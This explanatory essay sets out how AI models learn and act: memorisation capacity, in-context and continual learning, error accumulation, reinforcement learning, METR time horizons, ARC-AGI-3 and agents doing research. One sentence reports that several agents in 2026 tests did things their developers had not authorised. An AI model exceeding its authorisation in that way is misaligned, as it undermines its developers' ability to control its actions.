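What a network has already learned also affects what it can learn next. If developers then trained the text model on photographs, it might learn to complete them sooner than a network with random weights would, as the experiments with GPT-2's weights suggest.

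### How much can the weights hold?

Learning capacity is different from storage capacity, which is the number of bits of information that a model's weights can hold. Storage capacity doesn't determine what a model stores. The text model and the image model should have roughly the same storage capacity, since they share an architecture, but the information they store has little in common.

Ordinary text makes it hard to measure how much a network has memorised, because the network may predict a sentence well either because it has stored that sentence or because it has learned English. In *How much can language models memorize?*, John Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by training networks on random sequences, which have no general pattern to learn. A sequence of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048 carries 64 × 11, or 704, bits. If the trained network's predictions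 make it possible to encode that sequence in 104 bits, the weights must hold about 600 bits of information about it. Adding up these savings over the whole dataset gives the total that the network has memorised. As the dataset grows, this total rises and then levels off at the network's capacity.

Morris and colleagues estimate that GPT-style models can hold about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained hundreds of transformers, with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion weights. If the figure also applies to a larger model, one with 8 billion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens of about 4 bytes each would have:

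storage capacity: 8 × 10⁹ × 3.6 bits = 28.8 × 10⁹ bits = 3.6 gigabytes

training text: 15 × 10¹² × 4 bytes = 60 terabytes

The text is almost 17,000 times larger than the capacity, which leaves room for one bit per 520 tokens.

Other experiments have produced lower figures:

| Work | What the networks stored | Bits per weight | Capacity at 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random data | 3.6 | 3.6 GB |
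| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts | 2 | 2 GB |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 | 0.78 GB |

Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured factual knowledge, such as the fact that the capital of the USA is Washington, D.C. They got the same figure when they stored each weight in only 8 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used much smaller networks, the smallest of which stored only about 4,900 bits, so scaling its result to 8 billion weights is only illustrative. It describes its values as amounts that the networks did store, not as an upper limit for the architecture. The figure of 3.6 is also best read as an estimate for one kind of network and data, but the conclusion about 60 terabytes of text would hold even if the error were much larger.

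The model therefore cannot hold most of its training text word for word. Text is repetitive, so 60 terabytes overstates the information in it. But even if perfect compression shrank the text to a tenth of its size, the remaining 6 terabytes would be more than 1,600 times the model's capacity. Training has to discard most of the detail and keep patterns that many documents share. Morris and colleagues found that as they enlarged their datasets, their networks memorised until they were full, then stored less about individual examples and began to generalise.

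A model much smaller than its training data may still memorise a lot of it. At 600 kilobytes per book, 3.6 gigabytes can hold 6,000 books even without compression, so a model could reproduce some popular texts exactly. A small size also doesn't show that the model understands its data. A table of word frequencies is far smaller than the 60 terabytes it summarises, but it leaves out almost everything, including word order. To find out whether a model has kept the useful patterns, one has to test it on new text.

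The number of stored bits also reveals little about how useful they are. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, consider tasks in which a program can check any proposed answer, such as proving a theorem with a proof checker. A solver that had learned nothing could still succeed by trying every possible answer. Leonid Levin and Ray Solomonoff showed that a universal solver needs a time of at most

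T_U ≤ 2^ℓ(A) × T_A

where T_A is the time taken by the best program for the task, A, and ℓ(A) is the length of that program in bits. For a 40-bit program, the factor is about a trillion. If past training supplies building blocks that cut the description to 10 bits, the factor falls to about a thousand. Thirty relevant bits would therefore make the search about a billion times faster, while gigabytes of irrelevant facts would not speed it up at all.

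Achille and Soatto conclude that for such tasks the benefit of learning is the time it saves. They warn that a very large system with access to a checker could solve problems by brute force without acquiring any skill that carries over to other tasks. So a correct answer doesn't prove that the system has learned content, unless we also consider how much computation it used to find the answer.

### Learning from the prompt

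A trained model can learn some things from its prompt without any change to its weights. Given the prompt "3 gives 6, 5 gives 10, 4 gives", a good language model will probably continue with 8. This is called in-context learning, and a prompt with a few worked examples is called a few-shot prompt.

Next-token prediction produces this ability because documents contain so much that is new. If a novel introduces a character with an invented name, the weights cannot supply that name in advance, so a network predicts the later chapters better if it can reuse information from an earlier mention. Attention suits this because it can match the current token with an earlier copy and retrieve whatever came next. Almost every document has its own names, definitions or formats, so a procedure for reusing them lowers the loss across the whole corpus, and gradient descent builds it into the weights.

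Some researchers conjecture that in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference, in which a learner starts with a weight for each possible rule and drops the rules that the examples contradict. With made-up starting weights, the number example works like this:

| Rule | Starting weight | After "3 gives 6" | After "5 gives 10" | Prediction for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double the number | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 8 |
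| Add three | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 7 |
| Always answer six | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 6 |

The first example fits all three rules, so it eliminates none of them. The second leaves only doubling. Two examples are enough here because the learner started with a short list of plausible rules. A language model gets that list from its earlier training.

The same example shows a limit. Suppose the real rule is to double odd numbers and square even ones, so that 4 gives 16. This rule fits both examples, but it started with zero weight, and Bayesian updating only multiplies weights, so no number of examples can raise it. A real network isn't restricted to three rules, but what it can learn from a prompt still depends on its training. An image model trained on single photographs may learn to continue a striped pattern across a picture. That training does little to teach it to infer a task from a series of pictures,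 which is why Bai and colleagues trained their Large Vision Model on "visual sentences".

Training changes a model's weights, which affects every later use of the model, while in-context learning changes only the vectors that the network computes as it processes a prompt. The model therefore loses what it learned from a conversation when the conversation ends, which *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares to a form of amnesia in which a person cannot make new memories. Developers can save a conversation and supply it again, but it then takes up part of the model's limited input space.

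The two also need different amounts of data. In a 2020 essay, *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes used the example of quantum capacitance, a concept from physics. He was confident that a future GPT could learn it during training from many texts that use it, but doubted that one good explanation in the training data would be enough. He had little doubt that such a model could respond flexibly to new ideas in its prompt, but thought this would take it only a short way beyond the concepts in its training data.

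### Could a frozen model learn a new field?

Byrnes returned to the question in March 2026 with a stronger claim, in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. He considers a transformer trained to imitate another program as that program learns the Atari game Breakout from scratch. The program improves by changing its own weights over a million steps. The imitator's weights are fixed once its training ends, so it would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes using only the vectors it computes from its input. Byrnes thinks this is impossible. A commenter adds that a transformer's number of layers, at most a few hundred, limits how many successive learning steps it can carry out in one pass.

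Byrnes proposes a thought experiment in which developers remove everything related to linear algebra from a language model's training data, train the model on the rest, and then put several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that the model could not answer difficult questions that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. A human student spends weeks learning this, and her brain changes as she learns. The model has to work through the whole chain of concepts in a single pass through its layers for every token it produces.

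One objection is that a model can write notes for itself. Theorems on chain of thought show that written steps remove the limit on successive computations in principle. Byrnes accepts this but considers it irrelevant in practice, because a system could follow instructions for simulating a computer without understanding what the computer was doing. He regards the notes as extra pages of the textbook, which the model must interpret with the same fixed weights. He thinks no textbook could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model that had never encountered linear algebra.

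A commenter who disagrees argues that the notes needn't be like a textbook. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, and to try another explanation when one fails. The network also keeps a KV cache, which holds the key and value vectors it has computed for earlier tokens. The commenter thinks adding to this cache has much the same effect as updating the weights, but agrees that current models are bad at this kind of learning.

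The comparison with weights is only partly right. Cached vectors save the network from processing the whole textbook again, so Byrnes's description of each new pass as "fresh eyes" is misleading. But each layer can use only what earlier layers computed at previous positions. Conclusions from the last layer can reach the first layer only through the tokens the model writes, and a token carries much less information than a vector of several thousand numbers. The dispute is about whether models can learn to use that narrow channel well enough, and neither side can settle this by reasoning about the architecture.

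Byrnes says nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. He supports his prediction with indirect evidence, such as the billions of dollars companies spend on training data each year and the reports that models struggle with large, unusual codebases. Both observations fit his view, but we would also expect them if models learned from their context slowly or unreliably.

Attempts to train a model to imitate a learning method are also hard to interpret. *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, cited by one commenter, trained a transformer on the learning history of a game-playing agent, and the transformer then improved much faster than the agent had. Byrnes points out that the transformer had probably received a later part of the history, in which the agent was already playing well, so it might have learned how to play the game rather than how to learn it. The commenter conceded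 the point for that result. As a better test, Byrnes suggests stopping the recording before the agent reaches its best performance, then checking whether the imitator keeps improving past anything in its training data.

### Continual learning in 2026

If what a model learns from a prompt is temporary, developers can keep training it instead. Continual learning means adding lasting knowledge and skills during use without losing old ones, and its best-known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. Suppose developers continue training the text model on photographs alone. Training lowers the loss on photographs, but nothing in the calculation stops the loss on text from rising.

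A network with a single weight w illustrates the conflict. Let the loss on task A be (w − 1)² and the loss on task B be (w + 1)². Training on A moves w to 1, where A's loss is zero. Training on B then moves w to −1, which raises A's loss to 4. Training on an equal mix of the two would move w to 0, where the loss on each is 1. If the network had a separate weight for each task, it could learn both perfectly in either order.

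Larger networks have more room for such separation. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on the history of the field, reports that wider networks forget less on a series of image tasks, partly because the gradients from different tasks overlap less. Pretrained models also forget less than models trained from scratch, and this advantage grows with scale. The essay points out that developers already train language models in several very different stages, which would not work if each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before.

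But scale doesn't always help. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a study in which language models lost domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension as developers fine-tuned them on successive sets of instructions. Among models with 1 to 7 billion weights, the larger ones forgot more. They may have had more to lose, since larger models usually start with higher scores, but the result means we can't assume forgetting will disappear with size. On another benchmark in the survey, training on new tasks also weakened models' safety training and their ability to follow instructions.

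A lower score doesn't always mean the knowledge is gone. Hou and colleagues describe work on "spurious forgetting", in which a model stops applying its knowledge to a task but can recover the ability with little effort. Freezing the lowest layers during training largely prevented it. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* mentions similar findings from image networks. After performance on an old task had collapsed, their internal vectors often still contained the information needed for it, and retraining the output layers could then restore much of the performance. As in the heron problem, a network can have learned content that its outputs don't show.

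Developers can limit forgetting in several ways. The simplest is replay, which mixes some old data with the new. According to Hou and colleagues, a small amount of replay and a carefully chosen learning rate allowed models with 405 million and 10 billion weights to learn from new text while performing almost as well on the old. A model also tends to forget less when it learns from its own outputs, as it does in reinforcement learning, than when it learns from text written by others. The model already assigns its own outputs a high probability, so learning from them usually requires smaller changes to its weights.

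A network that keeps its old skills can still lose plasticity, which means that earlier training makes it worse at learning new things. Researchers were still studying the balance between stability and plasticity in November 2026, in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that standard techniques such as weight decay have reduced loss of plasticity too, and that the greatest weakness now is cumulative learning. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster. Language models have trained on far more tasks than any person, yet they don't reliably learn a new field as efficiently as that experience would suggest.

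Most products avoid changing the weights after release. They store notes, past conversations or reusable programs outside the network and put the relevant ones into the prompt. Hou and colleagues regard this as a general shift in the field, from learning in the weights to learning in the whole system around the model. Adding a note cannot damage an old skill, but a model can take in only a limited number of notes at once, and it has to make sense of them with unchanged weights. Byrnes thinks it cannot do that for a really new field.

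Other methods are meant to move knowledge from the context into the weights. In context distillation, developers train a model to make the same predictions without a document as it made with the document in its prompt. Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI presented in February 2026, uses a second network to turn a document into a small set of weight changes without a separate round of training. A few products update the weights during use. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has retrained its Composer model on data from its users as often as every five hours.

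These methods show that a model can be updated after release, but they don't show that the updated model improves as steadily as a person does. It is often unclear which parts of a conversation are worth learning, and training on everything can spread mistakes as easily as insights. Byrnes doesn't count Doc-to-LoRA as real continual learning, because he doubts that it lets a model develop new concepts and build on them. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues more optimistically that continual learning in the weights may be closer than people assume.

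### Who or what is the general learner?

People disagree about whether these systems are general partly because some judge the training recipe, some the trained model, and some the whole process, including the people who run it.

Byrnes's 2020 essay on the recipe discusses computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", the idea that general methods using computation tend to outperform methods built on human knowledge of a domain. Byrnes agrees, but points out that even if the best way to solve a problem is a general method that uses computation, it doesn't follow that every such method can solve every problem. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which searches through possible moves because engineers programmed the search. He guessed that a network that had to learn to simulate that search might run a million times slower.

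In a note added in 2023, Byrnes warns readers not to assume that he still holds the essay's views. Some of it is out of date. He expected the fixed number of layers to limit how long a model could deliberate, but models have since learned to write out long chains of reasoning. His reading of Sutton doesn't depend on that prediction. Success with text, images and robot arms is evidence that the transformer is a very general method, but it doesn't show whether the same method can acquire some other ability with reasonable resources.

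Some critics think we should judge the whole training loop rather than the recipe, because the network and the optimiser don't learn anything without data and a loss or reward. On this view, a generally intelligent loop would adapt to an unfamiliar environment without help, whereas today someone who already understands the environment has to choose suitable data and decide what to reward.

People usually make sure that the conditions set out earlier are met, namely that the data contain a skill and that the objective rewards it, so some of the intelligence needed to acquire the skill is theirs. Their contribution varies, since collecting a trillion words from the web requires little understanding of grammar, while designing a reward for scientific research requires a good deal of understanding of research. The argument therefore counts against calling the recipe a general intelligence, but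 not against calling it a domain-general learner, since that term only requires the same mechanism to work on many kinds of data.

A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 post draws the boundary even more widely, suggesting that a series of models, such as successive versions of ChatGPT, be treated as one learner. Users complain about invented legal citations, the developers change the training, and the next version invents fewer. The series does learn from experience in that sense, though slowly, and only because the developers are part of the learner.

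Another objection is that a finished model's large collection of frozen skills is not general intelligence, because intelligence requires learning quickly from little data. Critics point to AlphaStar, DeepMind's program, which reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. By one count, it took 60,000 years of simulated play, over 2,500 times as much as a professional could fit in by the age of 35. A frozen program also can't adapt over the next few games after losing to an unexpected strategy, as a human player can. If having a skill includes being able to adapt it when circumstances change, a high score on a fixed test overstates what a frozen model can do.

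The argument is strongest for work in which the situation keeps changing and data is scarce, and weaker as evidence of a general limit on what frozen models can achieve. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that a mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently than a language model, but that the model can still reach new insights, as some models recently appear to have done. AlphaStar is also an imperfect guide to language models, because it learned one game mostly by reinforcement learning.

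In 2019 François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, made the demand for fast learning more precise by defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it needed. Skill alone doesn't measure intelligence, because developers can bring a system to any level of skill at a given task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or practice. By this standard, the pretraining of large language models looks poor, since it uses vastly more words than a child hears, although some BabyLM models learned much of English grammar from 100 million words. Chollet's measure resembles Achille and Soatto's, except that it is mainly concerned with experience rather than time.

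The usual reply to both objections is that frozen weights don't rule out learning at run time. Some tasks in Gato's training data rewarded adapting to variations within an episode, and a language model can learn a rule from two examples in its prompt. Critics answer that such learning is short-lived. Gato could take in only about a thousand tokens at a time, so it soon lost whatever it had picked up. Later models accept much longer inputs, which weakens this criticism but not Byrnes's doubts about new concepts.

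The reply does show that a large model involves two learners with very different efficiencies. Gradient descent is a slow learner, trained on trillions of tokens in large models, and it produces a fast learner that may need only a few examples. Chollet's definition can apply to either, but for the fast learner, everything in the training data counts as prior experience. Learning to double numbers from two examples is impressive only if the model had not already seen thousands of similar lists. A fair test of the fast learner therefore needs tasks unlike anything in its training data, which are hard to find for a model trained on much of the public internet.

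## Why is a general learner not by that fact a general agent?

A model that learns quickly from a few examples is not necessarily an agent. If someone supplies the examples, asks a question and uses the answer, the model never has to decide what to do next, as an agent must. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects, and use this feedback to adapt how they act. General agency, in the sense used here, also requires doing this over long periods, in unfamiliar settings and with little help.

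### What recorded data can teach about acting

Suppose someone asks a model to find and fix the fault that makes an online shop charge some customers twice. The model has learned only by predicting the next token in text that includes many records of engineers fixing such faults. To succeed, it must hold a goal, choose actions, explore to get information, correct its errors and persist until the fault is gone.

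Learning to predict teaches a network something about goals. Knowing an engineer's aims helps predict what she will type next, so a network that represents them gets a lower loss. But accurate predictions lower the loss whether or not anyone reaches the goal. If engineers in the records often gave up on faults like this one, the best prediction after a few failed attempts is that this engineer will too.

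When the model chooses an action, the most common one may not be the best. With made-up figures, suppose that 70% of the recorded engineers began by restarting the server, which fixed the fault 10% of the time. The other 30% began by reading the payment log, which led to a fix 60% of the time. A good predictor restarts the server with probability 0.7. The user can improve on this by asking for the continuation of a *successful* repair. The probability of reading the log then becomes

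(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.72

This trick works only if the records show which repairs succeeded, and even then it can mislead. If only experienced engineers read the log, their success may have come from their experience.

Exploration is harder to learn from records. During pretraining, developers choose the documents and SGD samples them at random, so the network never decides what would be useful to see next. It can still learn from text how people investigate faults, but imitation goes wrong when those people knew something the model doesn't. For example, an engineer who has traced a fault to server 3 types a command to restart it. A model might guess the same command. In its training data, that command usually meant server 3 was at fault, so the model may then write as though it had found the cause.

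Recorded data also gives the network little practice at continuing after its own errors, because the recorded sequence stays the same whatever the network predicts. Some text does contain corrections, such as forum threads in which someone tries a fix, sees it fail and tries another. But these are people's mistakes rather than the network's, and most published documents leave out failed attempts.

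Persistence depends partly on things outside the network, which computes only when a program runs it. Records of long projects are also incomplete. A scientific paper may represent a year's work, but it contains few of the thousands of decisions its authors made.

The training data can describe every part of agency, but the predictor doesn't choose that data and isn't affected by the consequences of its outputs. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls such a system "open-loop". The network turns an input into an output with no check on whether the output is correct.

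### How small errors add up

If an agent makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ:

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time does very well on single questions but fails nearly two-thirds of hundred-step tasks. If ε is the error rate per step, success falls to 50% at roughly 0.69/ε steps, which is 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task an agent can complete half the time, so a gain that barely shows on single-step tests can matter a great deal over a long task.

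METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described the same pattern in the agents of early 2025. These agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025).

An imitator's mistake can also make the next one more likely, because it leads to situations the recorded experts never encountered. In the worst case, every step after the first mistake is wrong too. With an error rate of 1% per step, a run of 100 steps would then contain about 37 wrong steps on average, instead of one.

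The usual reply is that the formula treats every mistake as final, while a competent agent notices mistakes and repairs them. Suppose an agent goes off course with probability 0.01 at each step, and whenever it is off course it gets back on with probability 0.2 at each step. Over a long task it will be off course for a share of the time equal to

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.2) ≈ 5%

This agent has about a 95% chance of being on course at the end, whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000. The formula does not apply to it, even though while on course it makes new mistakes at the same rate per step as the agent that fails 63% of the time.

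That escape works only if the agent can detect and undo its mistakes. A failed software test reveals an error within seconds, but a weak argument in a report may go unnoticed for months, and an agent that deletes the only copy of a file cannot recover it. An agent that checks its work with the same network that produced it may also overlook the same problem both times.

OpenAI's figures on its own agents allow a rough test of the formula. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If mistakes were independent and final, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so the agents should have completed about 21% of tasks lasting four to eight hours. The estimate was 35%. In March the agents completed 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones, compared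 with the 5% the formula would have predicted.

Agents evidently fail at longer tasks less often than the formula predicts. One explanation is that they repair their mistakes. Another is that tasks differ in difficulty, so many of the failures on shorter tasks may be on tasks that the agents couldn't have done at any length. Researchers also choose which long tasks to give to agents, and may keep the hardest ones for themselves.

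### Is acting one more domain to learn?

One objection to separating learning from agency is that actions are just another kind of data. Gato already treated button presses and joint movements as tokens. By the chain rule of probability, a perfect predictor of an expert's actions would act exactly as the expert does if it had the same information, including when recovering from mistakes, so it would add no errors of its own that could accumulate. On this view, predictors make poor agents only because their predictions are imperfect and records of long projects are scarce, and better data would fix both problems.

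Pretrained models give mixed evidence for this. Asking one to think step by step improved its answers to reasoning problems almost as soon as people tried it, while no comparably simple prompt turned one into a competent agent. This could mean that next-token prediction teaches reasoning but not agency, though prompting is a weak test of what a network has learned. Prompting also failed to produce today's long chains of reasoning, but fine-tuning on only about a thousand examples later did. Pretrained models could also have some agency that a little further training would bring out but prompting does not.

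A related disagreement is about whether models fail at long projects only for lack of practice. A model that has never trained on a task longer than a few hours may fail at a month-long project simply because it has seen no examples of one. Sceptics answer that a person who had only done day-long assignments would struggle at the start of a year-long project but would probably learn to manage it along the way. The comparison is not quite fair, since students who have written only short essays often do badly on their first long research paper. They usually improve after a few attempts, though, so people and models may differ in how much practice they need, which is partly a question of continual learning.

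The objection is right that acting can be learned, and nothing in the architecture rules it out. But being able to learn to act doesn't make a general learner an agent, just as being able to learn from photographs doesn't give a text model the skills of an image model. If acting is one more domain, a model is an agent only if its training taught it to act.

Training a network to act also differs from training it on photographs. A developer can collect a billion photographs before training starts, but no dataset assembled in advance can include what happens after this particular network's mistakes, so the network has to act to learn from them.

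### Turning a predictor into an agent

Developers let a model act by surrounding it with ordinary software, which van Duijn and colleagues call a harness. In the online shop example, the harness puts the request and a list of available tools into the prompt. The model writes a command to open the payment log. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or the harness reaches a limit.

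The harness thus supplies some of what prediction leaves out, since the model receives the result of each action and the growing prompt serves as a memory. But not every program of this kind makes an agent. Wang and colleagues require an agent to diagnose what is unusual about its input, select among several responses, be able to use outside resources, and check its output so that it can try again. A program that always looks up documents before answering fails their test because it neither selects a response nor checks the result.

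A loop doesn't give the model good judgement about what to do in it. Developers train for that mainly with reinforcement learning. Its basic form is close to next-token training, as the two rules for changing the weights show:

Prediction: θ ← θ + η Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Reinforcement: θ ← θ + η (R − b) Σₜ ∇ log p(aₜ | everything before it)

Both rules raise the probability of tokens. In the first, the tokens x come from recorded text and all count equally. In the second, the model wrote the tokens a itself, R is the score of the whole attempt, and b is a baseline, such as the average score of several attempts.

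Suppose the model tries to repair the shop eight times, and the double charges stop in three of the attempts. With a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.375. The successful attempts get a weight of +0.625 and the failed ones get −0.375, so everything the model did in the successful attempts becomes more probable and everything it did in the failed ones becomes less probable.

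This training directly addresses the gaps in recorded data. The model's choices now affect its score, and variation between attempts is a simple form of exploration. Because the attempts contain the model's own errors, a habit of testing a repair before declaring success will tend to raise the score. So will persistence, since a model that gives up after ten steps scores nothing on a task that takes fifty.

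Reinforcement learning has its own limits. If all eight attempts fail, each gets a weight of zero and the model learns nothing, so training works only if the model already succeeds occasionally. Pretraining usually makes that possible, and the breadth of the general learner helps here. Long tasks are also inefficient to learn from, because hours of work may produce a single score shared by thousands of tokens. Training also requires a reliable way to compute that score.

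The last condition has visibly affected what models can do. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, found faster improvement on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both areas, and computers can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. If agency came automatically with general learning, we would have less reason to expect agency to follow the available rewards so closely.

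A model that has learned to persist may still exceed the limits of its task, and in tests during 2026 several agents did things their developers had not authorised.

### How long a task can agents complete?

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of agency over long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* defines a model's 50% horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each model's success to the logarithm of the human time. A four-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

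METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in March 2026 and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more. METR considered values above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. At a stricter success rate of 80%, the estimated horizon was about four hours.

The horizons have doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This trend is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analyst allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times are wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction,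 so a 16-hour horizon could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours.

Equal multiples of human time also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The line on METR's chart can be steady even when some stretches were much harder than others.

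In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks to its tests, along with some that call for judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America reports that models kept improving on tasks with checkable answers but did worse where judgement mattered. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

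The most direct challenge to the horizons comes from records of everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of agents. He calculated that agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in practice.

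Part of the gap arises because the two sides measure time differently. METR's testers are generally skilled but new to the code, and Naam notes that a specialist might finish up to ten times faster. He also calculates that benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one, but those horizons are extrapolated from a general index of capability. If the four hours for Claude Mythos Preview are used instead, the gaps are about 15-fold and 27-fold, and the tenfold difference in human speed could account for most of that. Some of the gap remains unexplained, since the OpenAI data runs to October and covers newer models that ought to have longer horizons. Real requests are often vague, and success at work is harder to define than success on a benchmark.

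### Learning to act in an unfamiliar game

Time horizons are weak evidence about exploration, because METR's tasks come with instructions. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, comes without them. It consists of simple turn-based games, all of which people can solve. The player has to experiment to work out what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities the games test: exploring, building a model of the environment, setting goals, and planning and carrying out actions.

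The best model scored 0.50% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning between calls and condenses long histories.

The difference shows how much persistence depends on software. With the Standard harness, raising the model's reasoning effort from medium to maximum improved its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 98.4% at every setting in that range. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history tripled its score, although the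 weights stayed the same. The Standard score is fairer for comparing models from different companies, but the higher score is the relevant one for whether a system can act in an unfamiliar setting, because the harness is part of the system.

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so it didn't succeed by trying every possible move. ARC Prize observed that it turned the games into compact logical rules and developed its own shorthand for planning and tracking the state of play. These results are good evidence that a trained model can explore and infer goals without instructions, and they refute the idea that such systems can only repeat procedures they have seen. They don't show that next-token prediction alone produced the ability.

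The games remain a narrow test of agency. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that, according to ARC Prize's organisers, a top score does not prove general intelligence because closed, deterministic puzzles lack the open-ended complexity of the real world. In such a puzzle, the same action in the same state always has the same effect, so one careful experiment can show what a button does. By contrast, an engineer who restarts a server and sees the double charges stop can't be sure that the restart stopped them.

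### Research with and without supervision

AI companies' own research is a harder test, and they have begun to measure how much of it their agents can do. The doubling of OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October conceals large differences between kinds of work. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), give these figures from OpenAI's study:

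| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing software to run and serve models | 25% |

OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved, so the rise over time doesn't reflect ability alone. Its researchers also said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people. Those working on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas, but one pretraining researcher said an agent had suggested important ones.

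Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude works under human supervision even when it leads, and Anthropic states that Claude was not fully autonomous on any subset of the work measured. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

AI can speed up research without doing it autonomously. After 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR reported in November that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that people remained in control and used the models mainly as assistants. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. The speed-up estimate is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic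 no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times, adds that the underlying tests favour easily checked tasks, and reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

Agents have done worse when outsiders tested them on whole projects. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's general capability index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

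In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and newer models may do better. But the agents failed where one would expect, given how developers train them. A program can check within minutes whether an experiment's code runs, while an expert may need days to judge whether the experiment answers the question.

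## Can such a model examine and change itself?

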